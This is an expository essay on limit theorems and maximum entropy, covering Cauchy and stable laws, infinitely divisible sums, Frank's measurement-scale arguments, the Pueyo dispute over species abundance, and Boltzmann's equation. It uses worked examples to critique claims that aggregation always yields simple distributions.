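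The clearest example is the Cauchy distribution, which has $\alpha = 1$. Imagine a spinning lamp one metre from a long straight wall, flashing at random moments. The positions where its flashes hit the wall, measured in metres from the nearest point, have density

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\pi(1+x^2)} .$$

The Fourier transform of this density is $e^{-|s|}$, so the transform of a sum of $n$ independent values is $e^{-n|s|}$. Dividing the sum by $n$ replaces $s$ with $s/n$, which gives $e^{-|s|}$ again. The average of $n$ values therefore has exactly the same distribution as one value. A single flash lands more than 10 metres from the nearest point with probability 6.3%, and the average of a million flashes is equally likely to be that far away. Kreinovich and Kosheleva state the general rule that the width of a weighted sum of Cauchy values is the sum of the individual widths, each multiplied by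 the size of its weight, so weights of $1/n$ leave the width unchanged.

The flashes still contain plenty of information about where the lamp is, even though Frank describes infinite variance as the loss of all information about the mean. Averaging is a bad way to extract that information, but the median of 10,000 flashes lies within about 3 centimetres of the right place 95% of the time.

Not every sum with infinite variance has a stable limit. Frank writes that all sums of independent observations from one distribution converge to a stable limit, while Bouchaud and Potters make an exception for "some very pathological cases". The St Petersburg game, a gambling puzzle from the 18th century, is a well-known exception. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2^k$ ducats if that happens on toss $k$. The chance of winning more than $u$ ducats, multiplied by $u$, keeps oscillating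 between 1 and 2 as $u$ grows, so the tail never approaches a power law. No choice of shift and scale makes the total winnings from many games converge to a single distribution.

### Why the usual list is short

These are the main limits, including the ordinary central limit theorem for comparison:

| Kind of aggregation | Limit | Parameters | Domain of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, finite variance | Normal | 2 | Independent terms, none dominant |
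| Adding, infinite variance | Lévy stable, $\alpha < 2$ | 4 | Independent terms from one distribution with regular power-law tails |
| Counting rare events | Poisson | 1 | Independent events, each chance tending to zero, total chance settling |
| Merging event streams | Exponential gaps | 1 | Many independent, sparse streams at unrelated stages |
| Multiplying | Lognormal | 2 | Independent positive factors whose logarithms meet the conditions for a normal limit |
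| Taking the largest | Gumbel | 2 | Most smooth distributions with tails thinner than a power law |
| Taking the largest | Fréchet | 3 | Power-law tails |
| Taking the largest | Weibull | 3 | A ceiling, approached as a power law |

For sums and maxima, few limiting forms are possible because a limit must keep its shape when independent copies are combined. A sum of $2n$ independent values from one distribution is also the sum of two independent blocks of $n$. If such sums approach a limiting distribution, adding two independent values from that limit must therefore give the same distribution, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The same holds for any number of blocks, and only the stable distributions, which include the normal, have this property. For maxima, raising the limit's cumulative distribution function to any positive power must preserve its shape, and only the three extreme-value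 types meet this condition. Frank also derives many of the forms in the table by maximising entropy.

### When the contributions change with their number

The consistency argument assumes that the contributions come from the same distribution however many there are. The Poisson limit does not satisfy this assumption, because each policy becomes less likely to produce a claim as the number of policies grows. Aleksandr Khinchin proved in the 1930s that if we allow any change of this kind, provided that the contributions are independent and each becomes negligible, the possible limits of the sums are exactly the infinitely divisible distributions. These are the distributions that can be split, for every positive whole number $n$, into a sum of $n$ independent, identically distributed parts.

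The family is enormous. The logarithm of an infinitely divisible distribution's Fourier transform has the form

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{isX}\right] = ibs - \frac{\sigma^2 s^2}{2} + \int \left(e^{isx} - 1 - isx\,\mathbf{1}_{|x|<1}\right)\nu(dx) .$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}_{|x|<1}$ equals 1 when $|x|$ is below 1 and 0 otherwise. The numbers $b$ and $\sigma^2$ describe a shift and a normal component. The Lévy measure $\nu$ gives the expected number of contributions of each size. It is zero for a normal distribution, puts weight $\lambda$ on the value 1 for a Poisson distribution, and is a power law for stable distributions other than the normal. But $\nu$ can be almost any function, so in general no finite list of numbers can specify the limit.

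An insurer's yearly claims show why this matters. Suppose two insurers each have a very large number of policies and expect one claim a year. The first insurer's claims follow an exponential distribution with a mean of €100,000. At the second, 99% of claims cost about €90,000 and the other 1% cost about €1.1 million. The two insurers then have the same mean and variance for a single claim, and so for the yearly total. But the chance that the year's claims exceed €1 million is about 0.06% for the first insurer and 1% for the second. A normal curve with the same mean and variance would give a chance of about one in ten billion.

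Spreading the same expected number of claims over more policies would not make the distributions of the insurers' yearly totals any more alike. Each total approaches a compound Poisson distribution, whose Lévy measure is the whole distribution of claim sizes multiplied by the expected number of claims. Step 1 of Millidge's argument therefore fails for claim sizes, although the policyholders' identities are lost.

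The insurers could instead grow by selling more policies at the same risk. If the second insurer expected 10,000 claims a year, the skewness of its yearly total would fall from about 4.9 to 0.05, and the normal curve would describe ordinary years well. A real insurer has a definite number of policies, so it doesn't approach either limit, and it is more useful to ask how many large claims it expects. If it expects many, their individual sizes average out, but if it expects only one or two, they dominate the yearly total.

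Kreinovich and Kosheleva report that a finite number of parameters can't describe all the possible limits for maxima once the contributions have different distributions. If those distributions may also change with the number of contributions, any distribution can be the limit. For a distribution with cumulative probability $F(x)$, suppose each of $n$ independent contributions has cumulative probability $F(x)^{1/n}$. The largest of them then has exactly the distribution $F(x)$. For sums, the requirement of infinite divisibility still rules out some distributions, including that of any quantity that varies within fixed bounds.

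### Limits that arrive too late

A system may also have too few contributions to come close to its limiting form. Frank doubts that variances are ever infinite in practice, because something usually limits the largest values. A sum of independent values with such a cutoff must approach the normal curve as more values are added. But if the values follow a power law over a wide range below the cutoff, getting close may take a very large number of them. Physicists call a running total of such values a truncated Lévy flight.

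Suppose a symmetric quantity has a size that starts at 1, exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-1.5}$, and is cut off at 10,000. The largest of 1,000 such values is typically around 100, so their sum behaves as though there were no cutoff. It takes about a million values for the largest to typically reach 10,000. The excess kurtosis is about 68,000 for a single value and still 68 for a sum of 1,000.

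The normal curve generally appears only when the number of terms is far larger than a quantity proportional to the cutoff raised to the power $\alpha$, according to *Heteroskedastic Lévy flights*. With $\alpha = 1.5$, a cutoff ten times higher requires about 32 times as many terms. This rule doesn't depend on the exact form of the cutoff, according to *Financial Modeling and Option Theory with the Truncated Levy Process*. A larger exponent makes extreme values rarer but can delay the normal curve further, which *Boundary problems for the fractional and tempered fractional operators* (2017) calls "a little bit counterintuitive". With a larger exponent, the largest value grows more slowly with the number of terms, so more terms are needed for it to reach the cutoff.

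According to *Cooling gases with Levy flights*, a sum typically needs 1,000 terms or more before the normal curve takes over, so Lévy laws often govern sums of realistic length. This is less damaging to step 3 than the insurer's case, because a Lévy law is one of the few limiting forms. But someone who relied on the variance would get the wrong answer. *Cumulant Approach of Arbitrary Truncated Levy Flight* (2010) reports that a full description in terms of cumulants needs all of them until the normal curve takes over, and only the variance and kurtosis after that. In the example with 1,000 terms, the normal curve with the correct variance implies that half of all sums lie within about 370 of zero, but half actually lie within about 175.

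Some power laws have a finite variance even without a cutoff, and their sums also converge slowly in the tails. Bouchaud and Potters give an example with an exponent of 3. Even for a sum of a million terms, the normal curve is an acceptable approximation only within three or four standard deviations of the mean. Further out, the sum keeps the original power law, however many terms it has.

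## Does maximum entropy extend the result beyond sums?

Each theorem behind the list of limiting forms covers one way of combining contributions, such as adding them or taking the largest. Nobody knows exactly how a forest or a market combines its influences, so step 3 would be much stronger if it didn't depend on the way they combine. Frank proposed a generalisation that would remove this dependence, in which any aggregation that preserves only certain averages approaches the maximum entropy distribution with those averages. Millidge relies on this when he writes that "any process of aggregation that preserves only variance" tends towards the normal distribution, whether or not the process involves adding.

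### Finding the distribution

The calculation has two inputs. The first is the list of preserved averages, which consists of some functions $f_1(y), f_2(y), \dots$ of the observed quantity $y$ and the values $F_1, F_2, \dots$ that their averages must take. The second is a measure $m(y)$, which gives the relative weight of each value of $y$ before applying the constraints on the averages. For example, if all sequences of $N$ coin tosses have equal weight, then $y$ heads have weight $m(y) = \binom{N}{y}$, the number of sequences with $y$ heads, which is 1 for no heads and $N$ for one head.

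Frank therefore maximises a version of entropy that takes the measure into account:

$$S = -\sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{m(y)} .$$

When $m(y) = 1$ everywhere, this is Shannon's entropy. The maximum must also satisfy the constraints, and the standard technique is to subtract each constraint from $S$ after multiplying it by an unknown number, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\Lambda = S - \psi\Big(\sum_y p(y) - 1\Big) - \sum_i \lambda_i \Big(\sum_y p(y) f_i(y) - F_i\Big) .$$

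At the maximum, a tiny change in any one probability leaves $\Lambda$ unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(y)$ to zero gives

$$-\log\frac{p(y)}{m(y)} - 1 - \psi - \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y) = 0,$$

and therefore

$$p(y) = k\, m(y)\, e^{-\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y)} .$$

The constant $k$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and each $\lambda_i$ takes whatever value gives the correct average. For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums. If $q$ is any other distribution with the same averages, substituting the formula for $p$ shows that $S(p) - S(q) = D(q \,\|\, p)$. This relative entropy is never negative, so $p$ has the maximum entropy.

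### From averages to familiar curves

Suppose only the mean $\mu$ of a positive quantity survives, so that $f(y) = y$, and the measure is flat. The formula then becomes $k e^{-\lambda y}$. The total probability must be 1, so $k = \lambda$, and the mean must be $\mu$, so $\lambda = 1/\mu$. This is the exponential distribution, which describes the waits between the Geiger counter's clicks.

If the variance around a known mean is preserved instead, then $f(y) = (y-\mu)^2$ and the solution is $k e^{-\lambda(y-\mu)^2}$. The constraints give $\lambda = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ and $k = 1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the solution is the normal curve.

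For the power law, the preserved quantity is the average of $\log y$, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean. Frank uses the measure $1/y$ and a lower limit $L$, which gives

$$p(y) = \frac{k}{y}\, e^{-\lambda \log y} = \frac{\delta L^{\delta}}{y^{1+\delta}}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{\text{average of } \log(y/L)} .$$

If the average of $\log(y/L)$ among fortunes above €1 million were two thirds, $\delta$ would be 1.5, and about 3.2% of those fortunes would exceed €10 million.

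Preserving both the mean and the average logarithm, with a flat measure, gives the gamma distribution:

$$p(y) = k\, y^{r-1} e^{-\mu y} .$$

Here $\mu$ is a rate, the mean is $r/\mu$, and $k$ again makes the total probability 1. The curve is a power law multiplied by an exponential. The wait for the Geiger counter's tenth click has this distribution, with $r = 10$ and $\mu = 1$.

To choose the measure $m$ for a continuous quantity, Frank asks which changes in how people measure it would not affect the information they obtain. If $y$ is the original measurement and $x$ is the new one, $m$ must satisfy $m(y)\,dy = \kappa\, m(x)\,dx$ for some constant $\kappa$. People can measure time in different units and from a different starting moment, so the permitted change is $x = ay + c$, and a flat measure satisfies the rule. If only ratios matter, the permitted change is $x = y^a$, which multiplies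 the logarithm by $a$, and the measure $1/y$ satisfies the rule.

The choice makes no difference to the power law, because $\lambda$ adjusts to absorb the extra factor of $1/y$. But when only the mean survives, the measure determines which distribution results:

| Preserved averages | Measure $m(y)$ | Maximum entropy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Flat, for positive $y$ | Exponential |
| Mean | $\binom{N}{y}$, for counts from 0 to $N$ | Binomial |
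| Mean | $1/y!$, for counts from 0 | Poisson |
| Mean | $1/y$, for counts from 1 | Log series |
| Mean and variance | Flat | Normal |
| Average logarithm | Flat or $1/y$, above a minimum | Power law |
| Mean and average logarithm | Flat, for positive $y$ | Gamma |

Suppose the only information that survives about a daily count of accidents is its mean, 2. Maximum entropy then gives a 13.5% chance of a day without accidents if we use the Poisson measure, but 33% if we use a flat measure on the whole numbers from 0 upwards. Knowing that only the mean survived is therefore not enough to determine the distribution.

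### Does aggregation really lose everything else?

This calculation selects one distribution from a set, without describing how a system would reach it over time or as contributions are added. The central limit theorem starts from a process, adding independent quantities, and proves that the higher cumulants of the rescaled sum shrink towards zero. Maximum entropy gives only the end point of a process that loses everything except the listed averages, and we would still have to show that a real process does this.

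Frank's treatment of the binomial distribution illustrates the problem. The usual derivation assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. Frank argues that the chance can vary between trials, and that the observations will still follow the binomial if the only information left is the number of trials and the average number of successes.

Take 100 independent trials, of which 50 succeed with probability 0.1 and 50 with probability 0.9. The mean is 50 successes, so the maximum entropy calculation gives the binomial for 100 fair coin tosses, which has a variance of 25. But each of these trials has a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so the true variance of the total is 9. The chance of 60 or more successes is 2.8% under the binomial, but the true chance is about 0.1%. In general, the variance falls short of the binomial's by $\sum (p_i - \alpha)^2$, where $p_i$ is the chance of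 success in trial $i$ and $\alpha$ is the average chance. The differences between the trials therefore affect the distribution of the total, and they still do if we add more trials in the same proportions, because the true variance stays at 36% of the binomial's.

Frank's claim would be correct for a slightly different process. If a new coin toss before each trial set that trial's chance of success to either 0.1 or 0.9, every trial would be equivalent to a fair coin toss and the total would be exactly binomial. The theorem he cites, by the statistician Yaming Yu, is also correct, but it proves only that the binomial has the highest entropy within a class of distributions with the same mean. The total with variance 9 belongs to that class. Its entropy is about 2.5, compared with 3.0 for the binomial, and the theorem does not imply that it will rise.

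In the binomial case, too much information survived. A process can also erase all the right information and still not end at maximum entropy. Suppose a meter's reading starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3. Every minute, the meter halves its reading and then adds or subtracts 0.5, depending on a fair coin toss. Halving reduces the variance to 1/12 and the coin toss adds 1/4, so after every step the variance is 1/3 again and the mean is still 0. After an hour, the starting value has practically no influence on the reading.

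The reading's distribution approaches a flat one between −1 and 1, although by Millidge's rule it should stay normal. The flat distribution has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.87 for a normal distribution with the same variance. The central limit theorem doesn't apply here, because the latest coin toss always accounts for three quarters of the variance. Everything about the starting distribution is lost except its mean and variance, but this doesn't maximise the entropy.

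A flat distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution between fixed bounds, but the starting distribution had no bounds. We only know that −1 and 1 matter because we worked out the answer another way, so it is hard to defend the rule by claiming that the bounds were the real constraint.

### A constraint for every curve

The same defence is available for any distribution at all. Take any density $p(y)$, use a flat measure, and constrain the average of $-\log p(y)$ to equal the value it has under $p$. With $\lambda = 1$, the general solution is

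$$e^{-(-\log p(y))} = p(y) .$$

Every density is therefore the maximum entropy distribution for some constraint, including the irregular density of three separate blocks that Frank used to illustrate the central limit theorem. To get that density, we give the gaps between the blocks zero probability and require an average of about 0.6 for a function that equals 0.79 on the left block, 0.38 on the middle one and 1.48 on the right one. But being able to get the density this way is no reason to think that a natural process preserved that average.

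Some constraints in the literature are not much more natural. Frank derives the Gumbel distribution for the largest of many values by constraining the averages of $y$ and $e^{-y}$. The derivation is correct, but it is hard to imagine anyone choosing the second average without already knowing that the Gumbel density is $e^{-y-e^{-y}}$. In the limit theorem for maxima, by contrast, the Gumbel follows from the tails of the individual values.

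Frank has used this objection against others. In *Measurement scale in maximum entropy models of species abundance* (2010), he complains that one can obtain any distribution by "tautologically invoking the sufficient statistics", meaning the averages that contain all the information in the data about the distribution's parameters. A constraint explains a distribution only if there is an independent reason to believe the constraint holds, such as conservation of energy in the case of a gas.

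### Frank's reply: scales of measurement

Frank's answer is that the constraints are not arbitrary, because they come from the scale on which a quantity carries information. He writes the solution as $k\,m(y)\,e^{-\lambda T(y)}$, where $T$ is the measurement scale. Adding a constant to $T$ changes only $k$, and multiplying $T$ by a constant changes only $\lambda$, so neither affects the distribution. A transformation $G$ of the observations is therefore harmless if

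$$T(G(y)) = a + b\,T(y) .$$

For a linear scale, the harmless transformations are shifts and stretches. For a logarithmic scale they are powers, which shift and stretch the logarithm, because $\log(cy^{\gamma}) = \log c + \gamma \log y$. *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* illustrates the difference with a ruler the length of a hand. The ruler works well for measuring objects in an office, but it can't detect whether a distant galaxy has moved one ruler length further away. For galaxies, only ratios of distances are informative, so the natural scale is logarithmic.

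Many quantities may change from a linear scale to a logarithmic one, or the reverse, as they grow. A scale that is logarithmic for small values and linear for large ones, $T(y) = y + b\log y$, gives the gamma distribution. A scale that is linear for small values and logarithmic for large ones, $T(y) = \log(1 + y/c)$, gives the Lomax distribution, which is nearly exponential at first and has a power-law tail. Frank combines linear, logarithmic and exponential pieces to recover more than a dozen well-known distributions, along with a few for which he could find no common name. The three blocks are not among them, so the restriction to simple scales does exclude some distributions.

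Frank later concluded that entropy was unnecessary. *Common probability patterns arise from simple invariances* (Frank, 2016) starts by assuming that shifting the scale $T$ by any amount multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor. If $f(x)$ is the probability density at scale value $x$, then $f(x+a) = \alpha_a f(x)$. For a very small shift, this equation becomes $f'(x) = -\lambda f(x)$, and its only solutions are proportional to $e^{-\lambda x}$. The constant of proportionality follows from the requirement that the total probability is 1.

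Frank derives the normal distribution from invariance to rotation. Suppose the horizontal and vertical errors of darts thrown at a board are independent and have the same density $f$. If the pattern of hits looks the same after any rotation of the board, $f(x)f(y)$ can depend only on $x^2 + y^2$. The logarithm of $f$ must then be a linear function of $x^2$, which makes $f$ a normal curve. The argument needs independence, because darts spread evenly over a disc also look the same after rotation, but their errors are not normal.

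These derivations replace the entropy calculation, but they don't remove the objection. Rearranging the exponential formula gives $-\log p(y) = \lambda T(y) - \log k$, an equation that Frank himself writes down. The scale $T$ is therefore the surprise of each observation, apart from a shift and a stretch. Every density has such a scale, so requiring shift invariance on it rules out nothing. The explanation therefore depends entirely on the claim that natural scales are simple combinations of linear and logarithmic pieces.

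Frank admits he can't explain why they should be. In *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* he calls this the greatest open puzzle, and suggests that a series of many complicated transformations may smooth into a simple one. This is only a conjecture, and it closely resembles the claim about aggregation that it is supposed to support.

Tree sizes show how much freedom there is in practice to choose the scale. Frank (2016), in *The invariances of power law size distributions*, fits data from a tropical forest with the scale $T(z) = \log(1 + az) + \gamma z$, where $z$ is the square of the trunk's diameter. His fitted curve is close to a power law for trunks between a few centimetres and about a metre across, and falls faster above that. He suggests that small trees grow multiplicatively and that large ones approach a limit, which is plausible. But he tried the diameter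 itself first, and writes of trunk area, "I ultimately chose area because it fit the data." He also warns that a scale can describe a pattern correctly even when its user is wrong about the cause.

### The dispute over species abundance

The choice between a measure and a constraint became a dispute in ecology. Ecologists who count the individuals of each species in a sample usually find many rare species and a few very common ones. One classic description of this pattern is the log series, in which the share of species with $n$ individuals is proportional to $\theta^n/n$, for some $\theta$ below 1. In 2007, Salvador Pueyo and two colleagues derived the log series from maximum entropy by fixing only the mean number of individuals per species and using the measure $1/n$.

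Frank instead used a flat measure and constrained the average of $y + b\log y$, which gives a gamma distribution. The gamma has an extra parameter and includes the log series as a special case, so it can never fit worse. Frank objected that the 2007 paper tied its measure to particular ecological assumptions, when $1/n$ expresses only the general idea that ratios matter. He also thought it arbitrary that Pueyo's group had to let the geometric mean vary separately to get from the log series to the gamma.

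Pueyo (2012), in *Comparison of two views of maximum entropy in biodiversity*, replied that Frank had no justification for the flat measure. Someone who knows nothing about $y$ also knows nothing about $\log y$ or $\sqrt{y}$, but at most one of the three can have a flat distribution. Pueyo instead derived the measure from symmetry. An ecologist who hasn't been told whether a sample comes from a backyard or a continent should use a measure that doesn't depend on scale. This requires $m(y)\,dy = m(cy)\,d(cy)$ for every $c$, so $m(y) \propto 1/y$.

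The choice of measure greatly affects the predictions. Pueyo's example is a set of Mediterranean diatoms (single-celled algae) with 107 species and 112,352 individuals. If only the mean is fixed, the measure $1/n$ predicts about 12 species with a single individual, while the flat measure predicts about 0.1. Pueyo reports that the data agree with the log series. He accuses Frank of removing the discrepancy with an ad hoc constraint whose parameter $b$ has to be fitted afterwards. Frank's version also fails to explain why the fitted gamma distributions are usually close to the log series, which Pueyo attributes to real communities deviating only slightly from maximum entropy.

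Pueyo is right that $b$ is an unexplained fitted number, and Frank admitted he could not say which ecological processes produce his scale. But Pueyo's symmetry argument depends on a rule for choosing a measure that excludes a constant factor $\kappa$, which Frank's rule allows. If we allow the factor, a flat measure is also independent of scale, since it stays flat in any unit. A constant factor in $m$ does not affect the final distribution, so it is hard to see why scale invariance alone should exclude one.

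Pueyo and Frank also treat the method as something data cannot refute. Pueyo holds that logic alone determines the measure. If logic had favoured the flat measure, its poor fit would, in his view, have shown only that a constraint was missing. Frank compares maximum entropy to calculus, which nobody tests against observations. This is reasonable for a mathematical tool, but Millidge needs a claim about how noisy systems actually behave.

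Frank later found a better reason for the disputed measure. In *Invariance in ecological pattern*, he and Jordi Bascompte observe that births and deaths change a population in proportion to its size, so their effects add up on the scale $r = \log n$, and they measure randomness on that scale. Since $dr = dn/n$, a flat measure on $r$ is the measure $1/n$ on abundance, and fixing the mean abundance gives the log series. They present this as a new derivation, but the formula is the same as Pueyo's and the justification is what differs. Ecologists can check whether a population's changes really are proportional to its size. They would not be if, for instance, ten animals migrated into an area every year regardless of how many already lived there.

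### Where mathematicians have proved convergence

Mathematicians can prove that a distribution of this form appears in at least two general settings besides sums. Jan Van Campenhout and Thomas Cover proved a theorem about one of them in 1981, which Frank cites. Suppose many independent quantities have the same distribution $g$, and the average of $f$ over all of them turns out to have a certain value. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of any one of them then approaches $k\,g(y)\,e^{-\lambda f(y)}$. For example, if someone rolls a huge number of fair dice and the average happens to be 4.5 instead of 3.5, a die picked from the pile shows a six with probability 0.35 and a one with probability 0.05.

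This theorem describes a single part when the total is known, so it supports using maximum entropy for one molecule in a gas with a known total energy. It doesn't imply that combining the parts produces a maximum entropy distribution. The theorem also uses the original distribution $g$ as the measure, so it can't determine what the measure should be.

The second setting is Markov processes, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. Suppose there are finitely many states, the process can get from any state to any other, and it doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period. Its distribution then approaches a single stationary distribution $\pi$ from any starting point, and the relative entropy to $\pi$ never increases. If a jump from one state to another is always as likely as the reverse jump, $\pi$ is flat and entropy itself rises to its maximum. Otherwise,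 the jump probabilities determine $\pi$, which may not have a simple form. The meter that halves its reading is also a Markov process, and its stationary distribution is flat between −1 and 1.

The 100 unequal trials do converge if, after their results are recorded, one of the 100 results is repeatedly chosen at random and replaced with the toss of a fair coin. The mean stays at 50, and after $t$ replacements the variance is $25 - 16 \times 0.98^t$, which is 22.9 after 100 replacements and 24.96 after 300. The distribution approaches the exact binomial because the replacements erase the differences between the trials, which adding up the results did not do.

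Frank gives an example from population biology, simplified from earlier work by Brian Dennis and G. P. Patil. A population of size $y$ grows at a rate that falls as it becomes crowded, and random good and bad periods affect it in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y(a - cy) + y\,z(t),$$

where $z(t)$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If $a$ is greater than $\sigma^2/2$, the population's size settles into a gamma distribution with $r = 2a/\sigma^2 - 1$ and $\mu = 2c/\sigma^2$. Suppose the growth rate $a$ is 0.5 per year, the population would level off at 1,000 without noise, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. Then $r$ is 3 and $\mu$ is 0.004, so the population averages 750 with a standard deviation of about 430, whether it began with 10 animals or 5,000.

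This proves that a process that isn't a simple sum can converge to a maximum entropy form, and two numbers, the mean and the average logarithm, are enough to describe the result. Growth, crowding and noise set both numbers, whereas step 2 would suggest that they carry over from the starting population. The population's original size has no effect on the result.

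## What happens when the parts influence one another?

Millidge's argument is about interacting parts, such as molecules that collide or traders who copy one another. The simplest limit theorems assume the contributions are independent, but if the influence between parts fades quickly enough with distance or time, their total still approaches a normal distribution, and the interaction changes only its width. In a gas, interaction even helps the argument, because collisions scramble the molecules' starting positions and velocities. However, at some phase transitions, where a small change in temperature reorganises a whole system, interaction can produce quite different limiting distributions.

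### Correlations that fade

Suppose a weather station records how far each day's temperature is from the seasonal average. Warm days tend to follow warm days, so let the correlation be 0.8 between neighbouring days and $0.8^k$ between days $k$ apart. The variance of a total is the sum of the individual variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. If each day has variance $\sigma^2$ and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between days $k$ apart, the total of $n$ days has a variance of about

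$$n\sigma^2\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k\right)$$

when $n$ is large. Here the correlations sum to 4, so the variance is nine times what it would be for independent days. An average of 900 days is therefore about as precise as an average of 100 independent ones.

In *Central Limit Theorem(s)*, Shalizi describes a number like this 100 as an effective sample size, and extends the cumulant proof to many dependent quantities by using it in place of $n$. The effective sample size must keep growing as more terms are added, so correlations can't be so strong that "fluctuations in one term shift everything forever".

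Hüttemann and colleagues require that, for each quantity, the sizes of its correlations with all the others have a finite sum. This condition makes the fluctuation of the average shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but it doesn't guarantee a bell curve. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a market will be calm or turbulent from then on. Each price change is $+1$ or $-1$ in a calm market and $+3$ or $-3$ in a turbulent one, with equal chances of a rise or a fall. The price changes are uncorrelated, yet as we add more of them, the distribution of their total approaches a mixture of two bell curves, one three times as wide as the other, and its excess kurtosis approaches 1.92.

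Mathematicians rule out such cases with a stronger condition called mixing, which requires events far apart in time to be almost independent. Let $\alpha(k)$ be the largest possible difference between $P(A \text{ and } B)$ and $P(A)P(B)$, where $A$ is any event up to some moment and $B$ is any event at least $k$ steps later. In the market, $\alpha(k)$ doesn't approach zero, because the size of one early price change reveals the size of all later ones. The central limit theorem holds if the quantities are bounded, their statistics don't change over time, the values of $\alpha(k)$ have a finite sum, and the long-run variance is above zero.

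A standard way to prove such theorems is to cut the sequence into long blocks with short gaps between them. The gaps contain a vanishing share of the terms, so leaving them out hardly changes the total, but they separate the blocks enough to make them almost independent. The ordinary theorem then applies to the block totals.

Under these conditions, adding up the terms erases most information about how they influence one another, as well as information about the terms themselves. The long-run totals would have the same limiting distribution under any other mixing pattern of daily correlations that summed to 4.

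Correlations that fade more slowly are much more damaging. If the correlation between observations $k$ apart were $1/\sqrt{k+1}$, the correlations would sum to infinity. An average of 10,000 observations would be only as precise as an average of 38 independent ones, and the limit might not be normal.

### Collisions and conserved energy

Molecules in a gas influence each other strongly, but only when they collide. If a molecule enters a collision slightly off its predicted path, it leaves at a noticeably different angle. By the next collision, the error has grown by a factor of roughly the distance travelled divided by the molecule's diameter, which is about 200 in ordinary air. In classical mechanics, an error of $10^{-30}$ metres would grow to the size of a molecule within about nine collisions, which take about a billionth of a second.

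This is the microscopic chaos that Millidge relies on in step 1. It can't change quantities that every collision conserves, which include the number of molecules, their total momentum and their total energy. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in Boltzmann's description of a hard-sphere gas, these and their combinations are the only conserved quantities that come from adding up a function of each molecule's velocity $v$. Collisions leave such a total unchanged for every distribution of velocities only if the function is a combination of 1, the three components of $v$, and $|v|^2$, which gives five conserved quantities in three dimensions.

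The conservation of energy leads to the Boltzmann distribution. Suppose one molecule exchanges energy with the rest of the gas, the total energy is $E$, and every detailed state with that total is equally likely. If the molecule is in a state with energy $u_i$, the rest of the gas has energy $E - u_i$. Write $\Omega(E - u_i)$ for the number of states the rest of the gas can then be in. The probability $p_i$ of the molecule's state is proportional to this number. Since $u_i$ is tiny compared with $E$,

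$$\log\Omega(E-u_i) \approx \log\Omega(E) - \beta u_i, \qquad \beta = \frac{d\log\Omega}{dE} .$$

Taking exponentials gives

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\beta u_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{-\beta u_j} .$$

Here $\beta$ is $1/(k_B T)$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Millidge obtains the same formula by maximising entropy with a fixed average energy. For a tall column of nitrogen at a uniform 20 °C, the formula predicts that the density halves every 6.1 kilometres of height. When $u$ is a molecule's kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}m|v|^2$, the formula gives a normal distribution for each component of velocity.

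The approximation works well even for a few molecules. If ten molecules share a fixed total kinetic energy, and every division of it is equally likely, the excess kurtosis of one velocity component is −0.19. For a litre of air, it would be about $-7 \times 10^{-23}$.

But this calculation assumes that all the detailed states are equally likely, without describing how a gas could reach that condition. Ludwig Boltzmann addressed the approach to equilibrium in 1872. Let $f(t,x,v)$ be the density of molecules at position $x$ with velocity $v$ at time $t$. For hard spheres, in suitable units, his equation is

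$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} + v\cdot\nabla_x f = \int\!\!\int \left(f'f'_* - f f_*\right)\big((v-v_*)\cdot\omega\big)_+\,d\omega\,dv_* .$$

The left side describes molecules moving freely. On the right, $f'f'_*$ counts collisions that give a molecule velocity $v$, and $ff_*$ counts collisions that change a molecule's velocity from $v$ to another value. The collision partner has velocity $v_*$, the direction between the two centres is $\omega$, and the final factor accounts for molecules colliding more often when they approach each other faster.

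Multiplying $f$ by $f_*$ assumes that the two molecules' velocities are independent before they meet. Given this assumption, Boltzmann showed that the entropy $-\int f\log f$ never falls. In a uniform gas, it stops rising only when $\log f$ is a combination of the conserved quantities:

$$\log f = a + b\cdot v - c|v|^2 .$$

This is again a normal distribution, and the density, momentum and energy of the gas determine $a$, $b$ and $c$. Boltzmann's equation describes a process that reaches maximum entropy, and mechanics gives an independent reason for the constraints. Frank's general version of maximum entropy lacked both.

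But molecules that have collided are no longer independent, and they may meet again. The exact motion is reversible and loses no information, so entropy can rise only in a reduced description such as $f$. For more than a century, it was unclear whether Boltzmann's assumption of independence could follow from the motion of the molecules.

### From colliding spheres to flowing air

The air in a room has draughts and warm spots, so it isn't in equilibrium as a whole. Within any small region, collisions bring the molecules' velocities close to a normal distribution in about a billionth of a second. But collisions can't create or destroy mass, momentum or energy, which can leave the region only by crossing its boundary. Momentum takes several seconds to spread through a centimetre of still air. The local densities of these quantities therefore keep changing slowly long after the other details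 of the velocities have disappeared.

To find equations for these densities, multiply Boltzmann's equation by $1$, $v$ or $|v|^2/2$ and integrate over all velocities. The collision term vanishes each time, because collisions conserve the corresponding quantity. Multiplying by 1 gives

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(\rho u) = 0,$$

where $\rho$ is the local density and $u$ is now the average velocity. This equation means that the mass in a region changes only when gas flows in or out.

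The equation for momentum is harder to use, because the rate at which momentum flows depends on the whole of $f$. But if collisions are frequent, $f$ is close to a normal distribution at every point. The local density, average velocity and temperature then determine the flow of momentum and energy, which gives the Euler equations for a fluid without friction. Small departures from the normal distribution add viscosity and heat conduction, giving a form of the Navier–Stokes equations. The abstraction for a moving gas is larger than the one for a still gas, because it needs five numbers at every point.

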